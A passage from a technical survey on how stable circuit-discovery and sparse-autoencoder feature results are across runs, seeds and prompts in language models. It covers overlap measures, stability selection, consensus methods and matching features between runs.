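| 60 | 50 | 35 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 80 | 74 | 0.70 |
| 110 | 100 | 110 | 1.00 |

The network and the errors are the same in every row. Correcting for chance would not remove the dip, since random 60-edge circuits in a graph with 32,491 candidate edges overlap by less than 0.001. Using more prompts would not remove it either, because even a tiny error decides the order of edges with equal scores. Beyond 110 edges, the overlap falls again as zero-score edges enter the circuit, and is back to 0.38 at *k* = 200.

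The same method can look perfectly stable if a researcher reports only the 10-edge or the 110-edge circuit, and very noisy if they report only the 33-edge circuit. Readers therefore need to see overlap plotted against density. The peaks of that curve also show where the scores have gaps, and so which circuit sizes are natural. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses to test its methods, already measures faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and scores the whole curve.

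### How close real features lie to the cut-off

Li measured how a hard cut-off affects graphs over autoencoder features. The autoencoders keep only the *k* top-scoring features. The experiments used five public pairs of autoencoders, each pair trained on two consecutive layers of a small Pythia model. Setting one feature's coefficient to zero at the earlier layer changed which features were selected at the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the coefficient by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

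When zeroing a feature changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the change in coefficients. Their share is large because a coefficient jumps from zero to about the cut-off when its feature enters. Li also tested a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, so coefficients grow smoothly from zero. At least one feature crossed zero in 69% of those cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the change.

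The same mechanism makes graphs from different training seeds look less alike. Using the autoencoders trained from different seeds, Li tried to rebuild each run's graph from another's by writing each feature of one run as a weighted combination of a few features of the other. The score was the share of the graph's squared size that the reconstruction recovered. It averaged 0.85 when the other run's graph kept all its features, but 0.47 when that graph kept only the features its own encoder had selected. Restoring the tenth of the unselected features nearest the cut-off recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth. These results show that much of the apparent disagreement between seeds comes from features that narrowly missed selection. The scores can't be converted into a Jaccard overlap, because they measure the size of the entries, not the number of shared edges.

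Features near the cut-off may matter little to the model's behaviour. In a test on subject–verb agreement with one pair of autoencoders, Li found that the entering features accounted for only 8% of an intervention's effect on the output. A graph can therefore change a lot between runs while the part that drives the behaviour stays mostly the same.

### What a mean overlap hides

The mean overlap between runs depends on the selection probabilities of all the edges. If a run selects edge *e* with probability π_e, two independent runs both select it with probability π_e², so

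$$\mathbb{E}\,|A \cap B| = \sum_e \pi_e^2, \qquad J \approx \frac{\sum_e \pi_e^2}{2\sum_e \pi_e - \sum_e \pi_e^2}$$

The sum of the π_e is the average circuit size. Very different sets of probabilities can give the same two sums, as in these invented cases.

| | Fixed core, changing fringe | Uniform uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Selection probabilities | 30 edges at 1.0, 150 edges at 0.2 | 100 edges at 0.6 |
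| Average circuit size | 60 | 60 |
| Expected shared edges | 36 | 36 |
| Approximate *J* | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Edges expected in all of ten runs | 30 | 0.6 |

In the left-hand case, half of each circuit recurs in every run, and a researcher could publish that half with confidence. The right-hand case has no such core. Kuncheva's index and the measure of Nogueira and colleagues also give the same value in both cases, since they depend on the same sums. A histogram of selection frequencies shows the difference and requires no additional runs.

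The histogram needs enough runs, however. With five runs, an edge with π = 0.6 has an 8% chance of appearing in all of them, so the uniform case would show a "core" of about eight edges purely by chance.

### Stability selection

Statisticians have long used selection frequencies to decide which results to keep. The best-known method is that of Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, who designed it for problems such as finding relevant genes among thousands. Applied to circuits, it would work as follows:

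1. Choose a discovery method and set it to return about *q* edges.
2. Draw a random half of the prompts, without replacement.
3. Run the method on that half and record the edges.
4. Repeat the last two steps about 100 times.
5. Calculate each edge's selection frequency, the share of runs that selected it.
6. Keep the edges whose frequency reaches a cut-off τ, which must be above ½.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that any τ between 0.6 and 0.9 tends to give similar results. They also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections, *V*. With *n* candidate edges,

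$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\tau-1)\,n}$$

The proof uses pairs of half-samples that share no prompts. Under the assumptions discussed below, the method selects a given false edge from one half-sample with probability at most *q*/*n*, and from both halves of a pair with probability at most (*q*/*n*)². An edge with frequency τ must be selected from both halves in at least a fraction 2τ − 1 of the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this for a false edge is at most (*q*/*n*)²/(2τ − 1), and summing over at most *n* false edges gives the bound.

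For GPT-2 small with 32,491 candidate edges, *q* = 200 and τ = 0.8, the bound is 40,000/(0.6 × 32,491), or about 2 false edges. At most 250 edges can reach a frequency of 0.8, since the frequencies add up to 200. Two false edges among 250 would be excellent, but if only 20 edges pass, they could be a tenth of the result. The bound grows with the square of *q*, reaching 51 at *q* = 1,000 and 205 at *q* = 2,000.

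The bound depends on three assumptions. The data must be independent draws, which is doubtful for prompts generated from a few templates, because every half-sample then contains much the same sentence patterns. The method must do no worse than random guessing, which is a mild requirement. The selection of false edges must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of any false edges would leave the probabilities unchanged, so every false edge has the same chance of selection. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, call this last assumption "very strong".

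Circuits are likely to violate this assumption. Two edges that leave the same component carry the same signal, so a false edge next to a real one may score far higher than a false edge elsewhere. Approximation errors can also inflate the scores of particular edges. If the gradient shortcut overestimates the same 30 false edges on every prompt, all 30 will appear in every half-sample and pass any cut-off, although the bound allows for about two. Subsampling only exposes errors that vary between samples of prompts.

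Shah and Samworth removed the exchangeability assumption by changing what the bound counts. Their version draws the half-samples in disjoint pairs and bounds the expected number of selected variables that the discovery method would rarely pick from a half-sample, instead of the expected number of false ones. With the figures above, the bound is again about 2 edges, but it now applies to edges that the method selects from fewer than 0.6% of half-samples. This guarantee holds for any method, even a badly biased one. It means the published edges are repeatable, but showing that repeatable edges are real takes a separate argument.

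Meinshausen and Bühlmann also ran a control that circuit researchers could copy. They shuffled each gene's values separately, so that the correct graph was empty, and then estimated a network of 160 genes with 12,720 possible edges. With the bound set at 30 false edges, stability selection returned very few edges or none, a much better result than the underlying method alone. But shuffling makes the false edges interchangeable, so this is the case where the bound should work best.

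### Redundant edges

Consensus by frequency can miss important edges when several of them serve the same function. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a similar result for the lasso, a regression method with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. When the data contain several highly correlated proxies for one important hidden variable, the lasso typically selects one of them, but stability selection with the lasso can fail to select any. If two proxies are interchangeable and each is selected in half of the runs, both fall below a cut-off of 0.8, even though every run selected one or the other.

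How redundancy affects a circuit depends on the discovery method. A mask trained from a random start may keep either of two redundant edges, so the vote is again split between them. Noising one edge at a time misses both, because the intact edge compensates. This happens on every sample, so the omission is perfectly stable.

One remedy, noted by Meinshausen and Bühlmann, is to record how often runs select at least one member of a set of related variables. Faletto and Bien build this into their method, which gives each cluster of correlated variables a combined score and keeps the original theoretical guarantees. The analyst must know the clusters in advance, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) points out that the method's performance depends heavily on them.

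The same paper shows that correlation also distorts set overlap. In its example, *X*₁ and *X*₃ have a correlation of 0.974, and *X*₂ and *X*₄ have a correlation of 0.994. A model that uses *X*₁ and *X*₂ has a Jaccard overlap of zero with a model that uses *X*₃ and *X*₄, even though the models use nearly the same information.

### Choosing the density by its instability

Liu and colleagues also use repeated subsampling, but to choose the graph's density. Their method, StARS, estimates a graph from each of many subsamples at every setting of the penalty. If a share θ of these graphs contain a given edge, two of them differ on that edge with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Averaging this over all candidate edges gives the total instability *D*. StARS starts from the empty graph, which is perfectly stable, and lowers the penalty until *D* reaches a limit, 0.05 by default. It returns the densest graph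 within that limit.

Liu and colleagues want a graph that contains the true one, whereas Meinshausen and Bühlmann use stability selection to find a smaller graph that lies inside it. Liu and colleagues give the example of gene networks, where later experiments can screen out a false edge but are unlikely to recover a missing one. A circuit researcher who plans to test every edge by ablation is in a similar position, but one who intends to publish the edge list as an explanation needs protection against false edges.

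The default limit of 0.05 is too loose for circuits because *D* averages over all candidate edges, and almost none of them ever appear in a sparse graph. At density *p*, *D* can't exceed 2*p*(1 − *p*), its value under random selection. This maximum is below 0.05 when the density is below 2.6%, so a method that picked up to 830 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges at random would pass. With the same number of candidates, StARS would stop at about 940 edges in the invented network with 110 real edges, and about 830 of those would have no effect. Dividing *D* by 2*p*(1 − *p*) corrects for sparsity. One minus the result is the stability measure of Nogueira and colleagues, apart from a small-sample adjustment.

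Liu and colleagues call the stability of very dense graphs "essentially an artifact", and under their rule any recovery in stability after *D* has passed the limit does not count. In the invented network, a limit strict enough to reject the 20-edge circuits would also stop StARS from reaching the 110-edge circuit, which is complete and perfectly repeatable.

Edge frequencies also don't show which edges occur together. Two edges that each have a frequency of ½ may always appear together or never do, and a pathway that uses both exists only in runs where they appear together. Müller, Bonneau and Kurtz (2016), in *Generalized Stability Approach for Regularized Graphical Models*, extended StARS to the stability of small subgraphs and found that requiring both edge and subgraph stability recovered the true graph better.

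### Consensus over settings and over prompts

Circuit researchers have begun to adapt these methods. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the analyst's settings and keeps the data fixed. It computes one attribution graph for a prompt and prunes it with several pairs of node and edge thresholds. Edges that survive every pair form the consensus circuit. Parekh labels edges that survive at least half of the pairs, but not all, "contingent" and the rest "noise".

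If each setting is stricter than the last, the edges common to all of them are just the edges the strictest one keeps. Parekh avoided this by combining strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds and the reverse. Across nine such combinations, the mean overlap between the pruned graphs was 0.33 for the model Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. These figures measure sensitivity to the thresholds, since no seed, prompt or network changed.

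The consensus circuit was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned graphs. A later abstract of *CIRCUS* reports 28 times, with 86% of the full graph's influence retained. Both ratios depend on which settings the analyst includes, because adding a setting can only enlarge the union and shrink the consensus. Survival across settings also partly reflects the size of an edge's weight. In a test with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had about 70 times the mean influence of edges that survived only one.

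Parekh therefore needed other evidence that the consensus is useful, and that evidence is mixed. Patching the consensus nodes on 20 prompts moved the output towards another prompt's answer by 19.4 units, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. But on 13 of 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus retained no more influence than an equal number of edges drawn at random from the union. The best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of the 50, although that setting can only be identified in hindsight. Parekh also says that the method has no formal error control, because a fixed list of thresholds does not meet the conditions for Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound.

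Nikankin and colleagues varied the prompts. They scored every edge on 10 bootstrap samples of the training prompts. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score were positive in some samples and negative in others, and on a multiple-choice task in Qwen-2.5 the share was 6.5%. A positive score means that the edge helps the model do the task and a negative score that it hinders it, so these edges have no settled role. The proposed filter keeps an edge only if a confidence interval for its score lies clearly on one side of zero:

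$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{B}}$$

Here μ_e and σ_e are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's score over the *B* resamples.

This interval is too narrow for the purpose. The spread of scores across bootstrap samples estimates the uncertainty from having a limited set of prompts. Dividing it by the square root of *B* gives the precision of the bootstrap average, which improves with more resamples even if no one collects more prompts. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has an interval of 0.01 to 0.19 with 10 resamples, which is entirely above zero, but its score would be negative in about a quarter of resamples. With enough resamples, the interval would exclude zero for almost every edge with a non-zero average.

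In all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, the filter improved the area under the faithfulness curve, which is higher when a circuit includes edges that help performance. It worsened the benchmark's other score, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, in four of the six. Nikankin and colleagues do not report how much the filtered circuits overlap between runs, so their results don't show whether filtering makes circuits more stable.

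### Agreement produced by averaging

A consensus procedure can give nearly identical results every time even when the underlying method does not. If 100 edges each have a selection probability of 0.6, two single runs overlap by 0.43. If a researcher makes 1,000 runs and keeps the edges found in more than half of them, all 100 edges will pass, and a second batch of 1,000 runs will return the same 100. The overlap rises to 1 although the network, the data and the discovery method have not changed. Averaging removes the randomness of the draws, and would do so for any procedure with fixed selection probabilities.

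The agreement also depends on the frequency cut-off, which has the same weakness as a hard cut-off on scores. With a cut-off of 0.6, each edge would pass about half the time, and two consensus circuits would overlap by only about 0.33.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking stability figure for a consensus method, a mean circuit overlap of 0.973 over 40 seeds. The procedure randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs a discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if its selection frequency is reliably above a cut-off τ and excludes it if the frequency is reliably below 1 − τ. Otherwise it abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

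That test used circuits of neurons in an image classifier, covering 100 classes of photographs, so it did not measure the stability of edges in a language model. Only the random deletions changed with the seed, while the network, the 50 images per class and the scoring rule stayed the same. With 1,000 deletions per run, a frequency near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so only neurons very close to the cut-off could differ between runs. Anani and colleagues describe the procedure as "stable by construction". By their description, the uncertified method it builds on uses no random numbers, so it would score 1 on the same test.

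The procedure also guarantees a more meaningful kind of stability, which is stability under changes to the data. An edited example can affect a run only if it is not deleted. If each example is deleted with probability *d*, all *r* edited examples are deleted in a fraction *d*ʳ of the runs, so the edits can lower a component's frequency by at most 1 − *d*ʳ. A component with a frequency above τ therefore stays in a majority of runs as long as τ − (1 − *d*ʳ) is at least ½. The image experiments used *d* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, so the guarantee covers one edited example.

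According to the published theorem, the certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. In the image experiments, one edit could lower a component's frequency from 0.95 to 0.55. The component would still have a majority, but the procedure would abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

Larger guarantees require deleting more of the data. For two of the three language tasks, Anani and colleagues set *d* to 0.99, which protects against 42 edits to a set of 100 prompts in one task and 50 in the other. Each run then uses one prompt on average, and 37% of runs use none. The guarantee is large because a run rarely includes an edited prompt. It applies to a vote among circuits that come from one or two prompts each.

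The best certified circuit reached 95% accuracy on photographs of its own class using 34% of the neurons, while the best uncertified one reached 83% using 70%. Averaging alone does not explain this improvement, because a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was less accurate than certification. These figures don't measure faithfulness, because a circuit can exceed the full network's accuracy of 78% by discarding neurons that favour other classes.

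Anani and colleagues also repeated circuit discovery on new images of the same classes, including blurred photographs and photographs in unusual settings. This is a harder test than changing the deletion seed, because the data change as well. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than the uncertified ones did, except on one image set where both varied widely. The comparison used only the circuit size at which certification had its largest accuracy advantage, so it does not show how overlap changes with density. An equivalent test for a language model would divide the prompts by template, run the whole consensus procedure on each part, and compare the resulting circuits at several densities.

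## Matching features and components between runs

All the overlap measures so far assume that the runs choose from one fixed list of candidate edges, but no such list exists when each run learns its own units. Feature 18 of one autoencoder has no particular relation to feature 18 of another, because the number is only a position in a table of weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an autoencoder's features doesn't change what it computes, provided the encoder and decoder get the same new order. A comparison by number would find almost no overlap between the original and the shuffled copy, even though their features are identical.

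The 12 attention heads in a layer of GPT-2 small could also be arranged in any of 479 million orders without affecting the output. If someone trains the network again, any head in layer 5, or a head in a different layer, may do what head 5.1 did.

When two runs start from the same initial values, a feature often has the same index in both, which makes features look more reproducible than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on that shared seed.

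### The matching step

Researchers match features by comparing their directions in activation space. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This table gives invented cosines between three features of run A and three of run B.

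| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule matches each A feature to its closest B feature, which here assigns B1 to both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.07. A pair counts as shared if its cosine similarity reaches a cut-off, most often 0.7.

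| Cut-off | Shared, one-to-one | Shared, closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The two rules give nearly the same answer on real autoencoders. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978. The cut-off and the size of the dictionary (the autoencoder's full set of features) matter more. If each run in the example had three more features with no counterpart in the other run, the shared fraction at a cut-off of 0.7 would fall from two thirds to one third, even though both runs would still have found the same two features.

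Some researchers also require the encoder directions to match, which can greatly reduce the share of features that match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one set-up, 48% of features had a decoder match with a cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed a strict test introduced by Paulo and Belrose. That test matches features separately by encoder and by decoder, and requires both to give the same partner and both cosines to reach 0.7.

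### The chance level of a best match

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In *d* dimensions, the expected size of their cosine is √(2/π*d*), which Jedryszek and Crook put at 0.035 for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M. But matching takes the best of many candidates, and the best of *F* random directions has an expected cosine of roughly

$$c_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

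Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK autoencoders, which keep only the *k* top-scoring features, on Pythia-70M. The average best-match similarity between seeds was at most 0.32. Random dictionaries with 16,384 features in 512 dimensions would produce just under 0.2, more than half of that.

Chance levels are much higher in small synthetic tests. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should make feature consistency a standard criterion, and propose measuring it by the average absolute cosine over one-to-one matched pairs. They tested the measure on artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 against the true features, and older ReLU autoencoders scored 0.63. But in 8 dimensions, the closest of 16 random directions to a given feature has a median absolute cosine of 0.68 with it. One-to-one matching lowers this only a little,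 so a random dictionary would score about as well as the ReLU autoencoders did.

In several hundred dimensions, random directions almost never reach a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7. But learned directions are not random, and two dictionaries may resemble each other merely because both follow the directions in which the activations vary most. A baseline that accounts for this has to use trained dictionaries, for instance ones trained on artificial data with the same covariance as the activations.

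### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial values. Judged by cosine similarity, the matched pairs of features fell into two groups, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs. By the strict test, the runs shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

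They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs, but about 35% were. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, as in the earlier example of a fixed core and a changing fringe.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of them, and 10% in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of features that almost never recur, but they still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens.

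Song and colleagues are more optimistic about TopK autoencoders. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, three runs with 16,384 features reached an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched features. This is a best case, because they chose the training settings that scored highest on the same measure. Features that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens averaged 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones.

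The figures of 42%, 75% and 0.80 are compatible because they measure different things. Paulo and Belrose count features that pass both the encoder and decoder tests, Gerasimov and colleagues average a recurrence rate based on the decoder alone, and Song and colleagues average cosine similarity without a cut-off. The studies also differ in layer, dictionary size and length of training.

Graphs over features recur less than these figures suggest, because an edge can recur only if the features at both ends do. If 42% of features have a counterpart and the two ends match independently, only 18% of the edges can reappear, and the Jaccard overlap of two equally large graphs can't exceed about 0.10. The limit is higher for graphs that favour frequently active features. Studies of feature graphs should report separately how many edges are missing because an endpoint has no match and how many are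 missing between matched features.

### Which autoencoders repeat better

The type of autoencoder affects how often its features recur. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2. ReLU autoencoders keep every positive score and rely on a penalty to make most scores zero, while JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features per position | Variance explained | Recur in at least 95% of runs | Recur in at most 5% |
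|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

ReLU features recur most often. The autoencoders in the first two rows explain the same share of variance, so poorer reconstruction alone doesn't explain ReLU's advantage. However, the ReLU autoencoder uses almost three times as many active features to reach that share. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable than TopK, even at the same sparsity.

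Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Their measure may explain part of the disagreement, because it averages over the whole dictionary, and their ReLU dictionaries had many features that rarely activated and rarely matched. They also give a theoretical reason to prefer TopK. If an autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly from *k* features, and no two different combinations of *k* features produce the same activation, then sufficiently varied data determine the features uniquely, apart from order and scale. Real autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and the TopK autoencoders in the table leave 11% to 14% of the variance unexplained.

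The amount of training data also affects how well features match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the encoder and decoder assignments gave the same partner for 67% of features after 5 million activations, but only 2% of features passed the strict test. After 50 million, the figures were 83% and 29%. For ReLU, 47% passed the strict test after 50 million. But reconstruction came close to the reference with far less data.

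However, these runs probably shared their initial values. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen otherwise. Features might match less well between runs with independent initial values.

Jedryszek and Crook raised agreement by penalizing large weights. In TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also killed most of the features, and in one configuration only 1,699 of 16,384 were still live. The number of shared features in that configuration rose from at most 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but did not compare the penalized autoencoder with an ordinary one of that size.

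Another design, the archetypal autoencoder, ties its features to reference points taken from the data. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites work that traced the design's stability to its initialization and to the metric used to measure that stability.

### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction and still activate on different inputs. Li's own experiment tests whether matched features do the same thing in the network. It uses five autoencoders for each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size, covering two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of vectors). Li ablated a feature, then its match from another run, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared size of the difference between the two changes was at most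 a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the first feature.

The pass rates were 12%, 41% and 70%. When Li reassigned the matches at random among the learned features, none of 4,608 pairs passed. In the control using artificial data with the same covariance, which Li ran in two of the three settings, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Chance therefore explains almost none of the agreement.

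No pair passed unless its encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7, but many pairs above that level failed. Of these close matches, 59% passed in the worst setting and 89% in the best. The size of the mismatch at the ablated layer helps explain the failures. Relative to the first feature's contribution, it is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* measures how much the two features activate on the same inputs (also as a cosine), and *r* is the ratio of their activation strengths. For any *r*, this quantity is at least 1 − (*cρ*)², so it can be a quarter or less only if *cρ* is at least 0.87. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is therefore too low even for features that activate on exactly the same inputs. Predictions of the output test based on this quantity were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the original test images.

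The choice of matching rule matters less when ranking methods than when deciding whether to trust a particular matched pair of features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features of the image model CLIP once by decoder direction and once by activation on 50,000 images, and the methods ranked the same under both rules.

Features that recur also tend to be easier to describe. In a common test, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict where the feature activates. Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect scores among features that recur in nearly every run as among those that almost never do. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of non-recurring features and 11% of recurring ones. But some features that don't recur also have good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose report a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme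 Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its alignment with its match in the other run was only 0.10.

The evidence on causal usefulness is less complete. Gerasimov and colleagues still found that recurring features carry most of the signal when they removed four times as many non-recurring features, which are less active. Jedryszek and Crook tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the activations to change the generated text. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with the weight penalty and 6.3% without it, but this compares whole dictionaries rather than recurring and non-recurring features. The 13.0% figure also excludes 115 of the 300 penalized features, which had no valid description. Counting them as failures lowers it to 8.0%.

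### Subspaces that recur when features do not

Suppose a network represents something in a plane. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can describe every point in it, so one run may learn one pair of directions and the next run a rotated pair. The features then fail to match, even though both pairs have the same span (the set of all their weighted combinations).

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern among the features that rarely recur. These features occupied 59% to 65% of the full space's effective dimensions, while the recurring ones occupied about 80%. The main directions of the rarely recurring features in one run also captured the rarely recurring features in other runs almost as well as those in the same run.

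Subspaces also overlap by chance. On average, a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures 60% of the squared length of any direction. A match between large subspaces is therefore weak evidence, and the important measure is how much more a small number of directions captures than expected by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show that shared subspaces can cause the instability. They generated data in 32 dimensions from 80 unrestricted features and 20 confined to one plane. The unrestricted features recurred almost every time, but those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

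Attribution graphs are also easier to recover from combinations of features than from one-to-one matches. In Li's study, one-to-one matching recovered 22% of a graph's squared size from another seed's graph, while sparse combinations recovered 57%. A single counterpart could fit only 20% of decoder directions.

Combinations helped much less in Li's ablation experiment. Using a weighted sum of the other run's features instead of the single match raised the number of passing pairs from 304 to 345 out of 2,560 in the hardest setting, and by similarly small amounts in the others. One likely reason is that a sum must match both the original feature's direction and when it activates. A shared span therefore shows that two runs describe the same region of activation space, but not that an edge between two features means the same thing in both graphs.

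### Networks trained again

Retraining the language model changes its activation space, so the same feature will usually point in a different direction in the new network. Researchers therefore can't compare directions by cosine similarity and instead check whether units activate on the same inputs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues correlated neurons across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% had consistent counterparts. An older study, which Li cites, found that some units had a single partner in the other network and others were shared only within subspaces. For autoencoder features, Ghosh and colleagues cite work that found similar feature spaces even across different language models.

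The same roles may recur in a circuit even when different heads fill them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models during training. Different heads took over particular roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Like the earlier comparison across model sizes, this study didn't test whether circuits are stable across seeds.

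Researchers could compare circuits between retrained networks by testing every head for a role, such as copying names, and then comparing the edges between roles. This would be coarser than comparing edge lists, since a network with three name-copying heads could count as identical to one with five. It would also depend on the role tests being correct.

*PhysSAE* (2026) examines physics-informed networks, which learn to solve differential equations. It reports that autoencoders trained on the same network had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features, while a summary measure of where causal effects are concentrated was stable across retrained networks. This measure can be stable even if the effects come from different features.

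### Two readings of a feature that does not recur

A feature that appears in only one run may be an artefact of the dictionary, meaning a direction that helped that run reconstruct activations but that the network doesn't use as a unit. It may also be real, if the network has far more features than the dictionary can hold and each run learns a different sample of them.

Much of the evidence fits the idea that each run learns a sample of a larger set of features. Rare features recur less often, larger dictionaries agree less, and some features found in only one run have clear descriptions. Song and colleagues simulated this situation by giving an autoencoder room for 80 features when the data contained 800. The average matched cosine was 0.60 between runs and 0.75 against the true features. But runs also agreed imperfectly when the autoencoder had room for 160 features and the data contained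 only 80. The learned dictionaries matched the true features closely, with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77 because the runs filled the spare places differently. Low overlap is therefore compatible with a dictionary that is either too small or too large.

The small effect of removing non-recurring features in GPT-2 suggests that many of them are artefacts or at least unimportant. In another experiment, however, Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often and trained them further. Some of those features moved towards directions that recur less, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

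If dictionaries sample from a larger set of real features, the graph is incomplete, but an edge that disappears in the next run may still be correct. If the feature at one end of that edge is an artefact, the edge connects to something the network does not use. The overlap between runs can be the same in both cases.

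## How much circuits found in one language model vary

Researchers who repeat circuit discovery on one trained model can compare edge lists directly, because the model's heads, MLPs and edges stay the same. Any difference between runs comes from the prompts or the method's settings.

Most measurements of this kind use edge attribution patching (EAP), a gradient-based approximation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned it into a discovery method by scoring every edge and keeping the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores. A later version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

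### Edge effects on single prompts

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge effects in GPT-2 small for each prompt in the indirect-object task and in Greater-Than, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1352 to the year 13" with a later year. The standard deviation of the exact effects was about half their mean, but with the gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean.

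When the standard deviation of an edge's score equals the mean score instead of half the mean, researchers need four times as many prompts to estimate that mean equally well.

Using more prompts doesn't correct errors that the gradient shortcut makes in the same direction every time. Makou and colleagues cite a comparison on completing Python docstrings, where gradient scores explained only about 27% of the variance in the scores from actual patching. They add that the shortcut still recovers known circuits well, because selecting a circuit depends more on the order of the scores than on their size.

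### Resampled, fresh and paraphrased prompts

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.561 when they bootstrapped the original dataset 100 times, 0.790 when they generated fresh datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts.

These averages don't cover the same cases, since the paraphrase test left out subject–verb agreement. The table gives the separate results. (The paper lists none for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than.)

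| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
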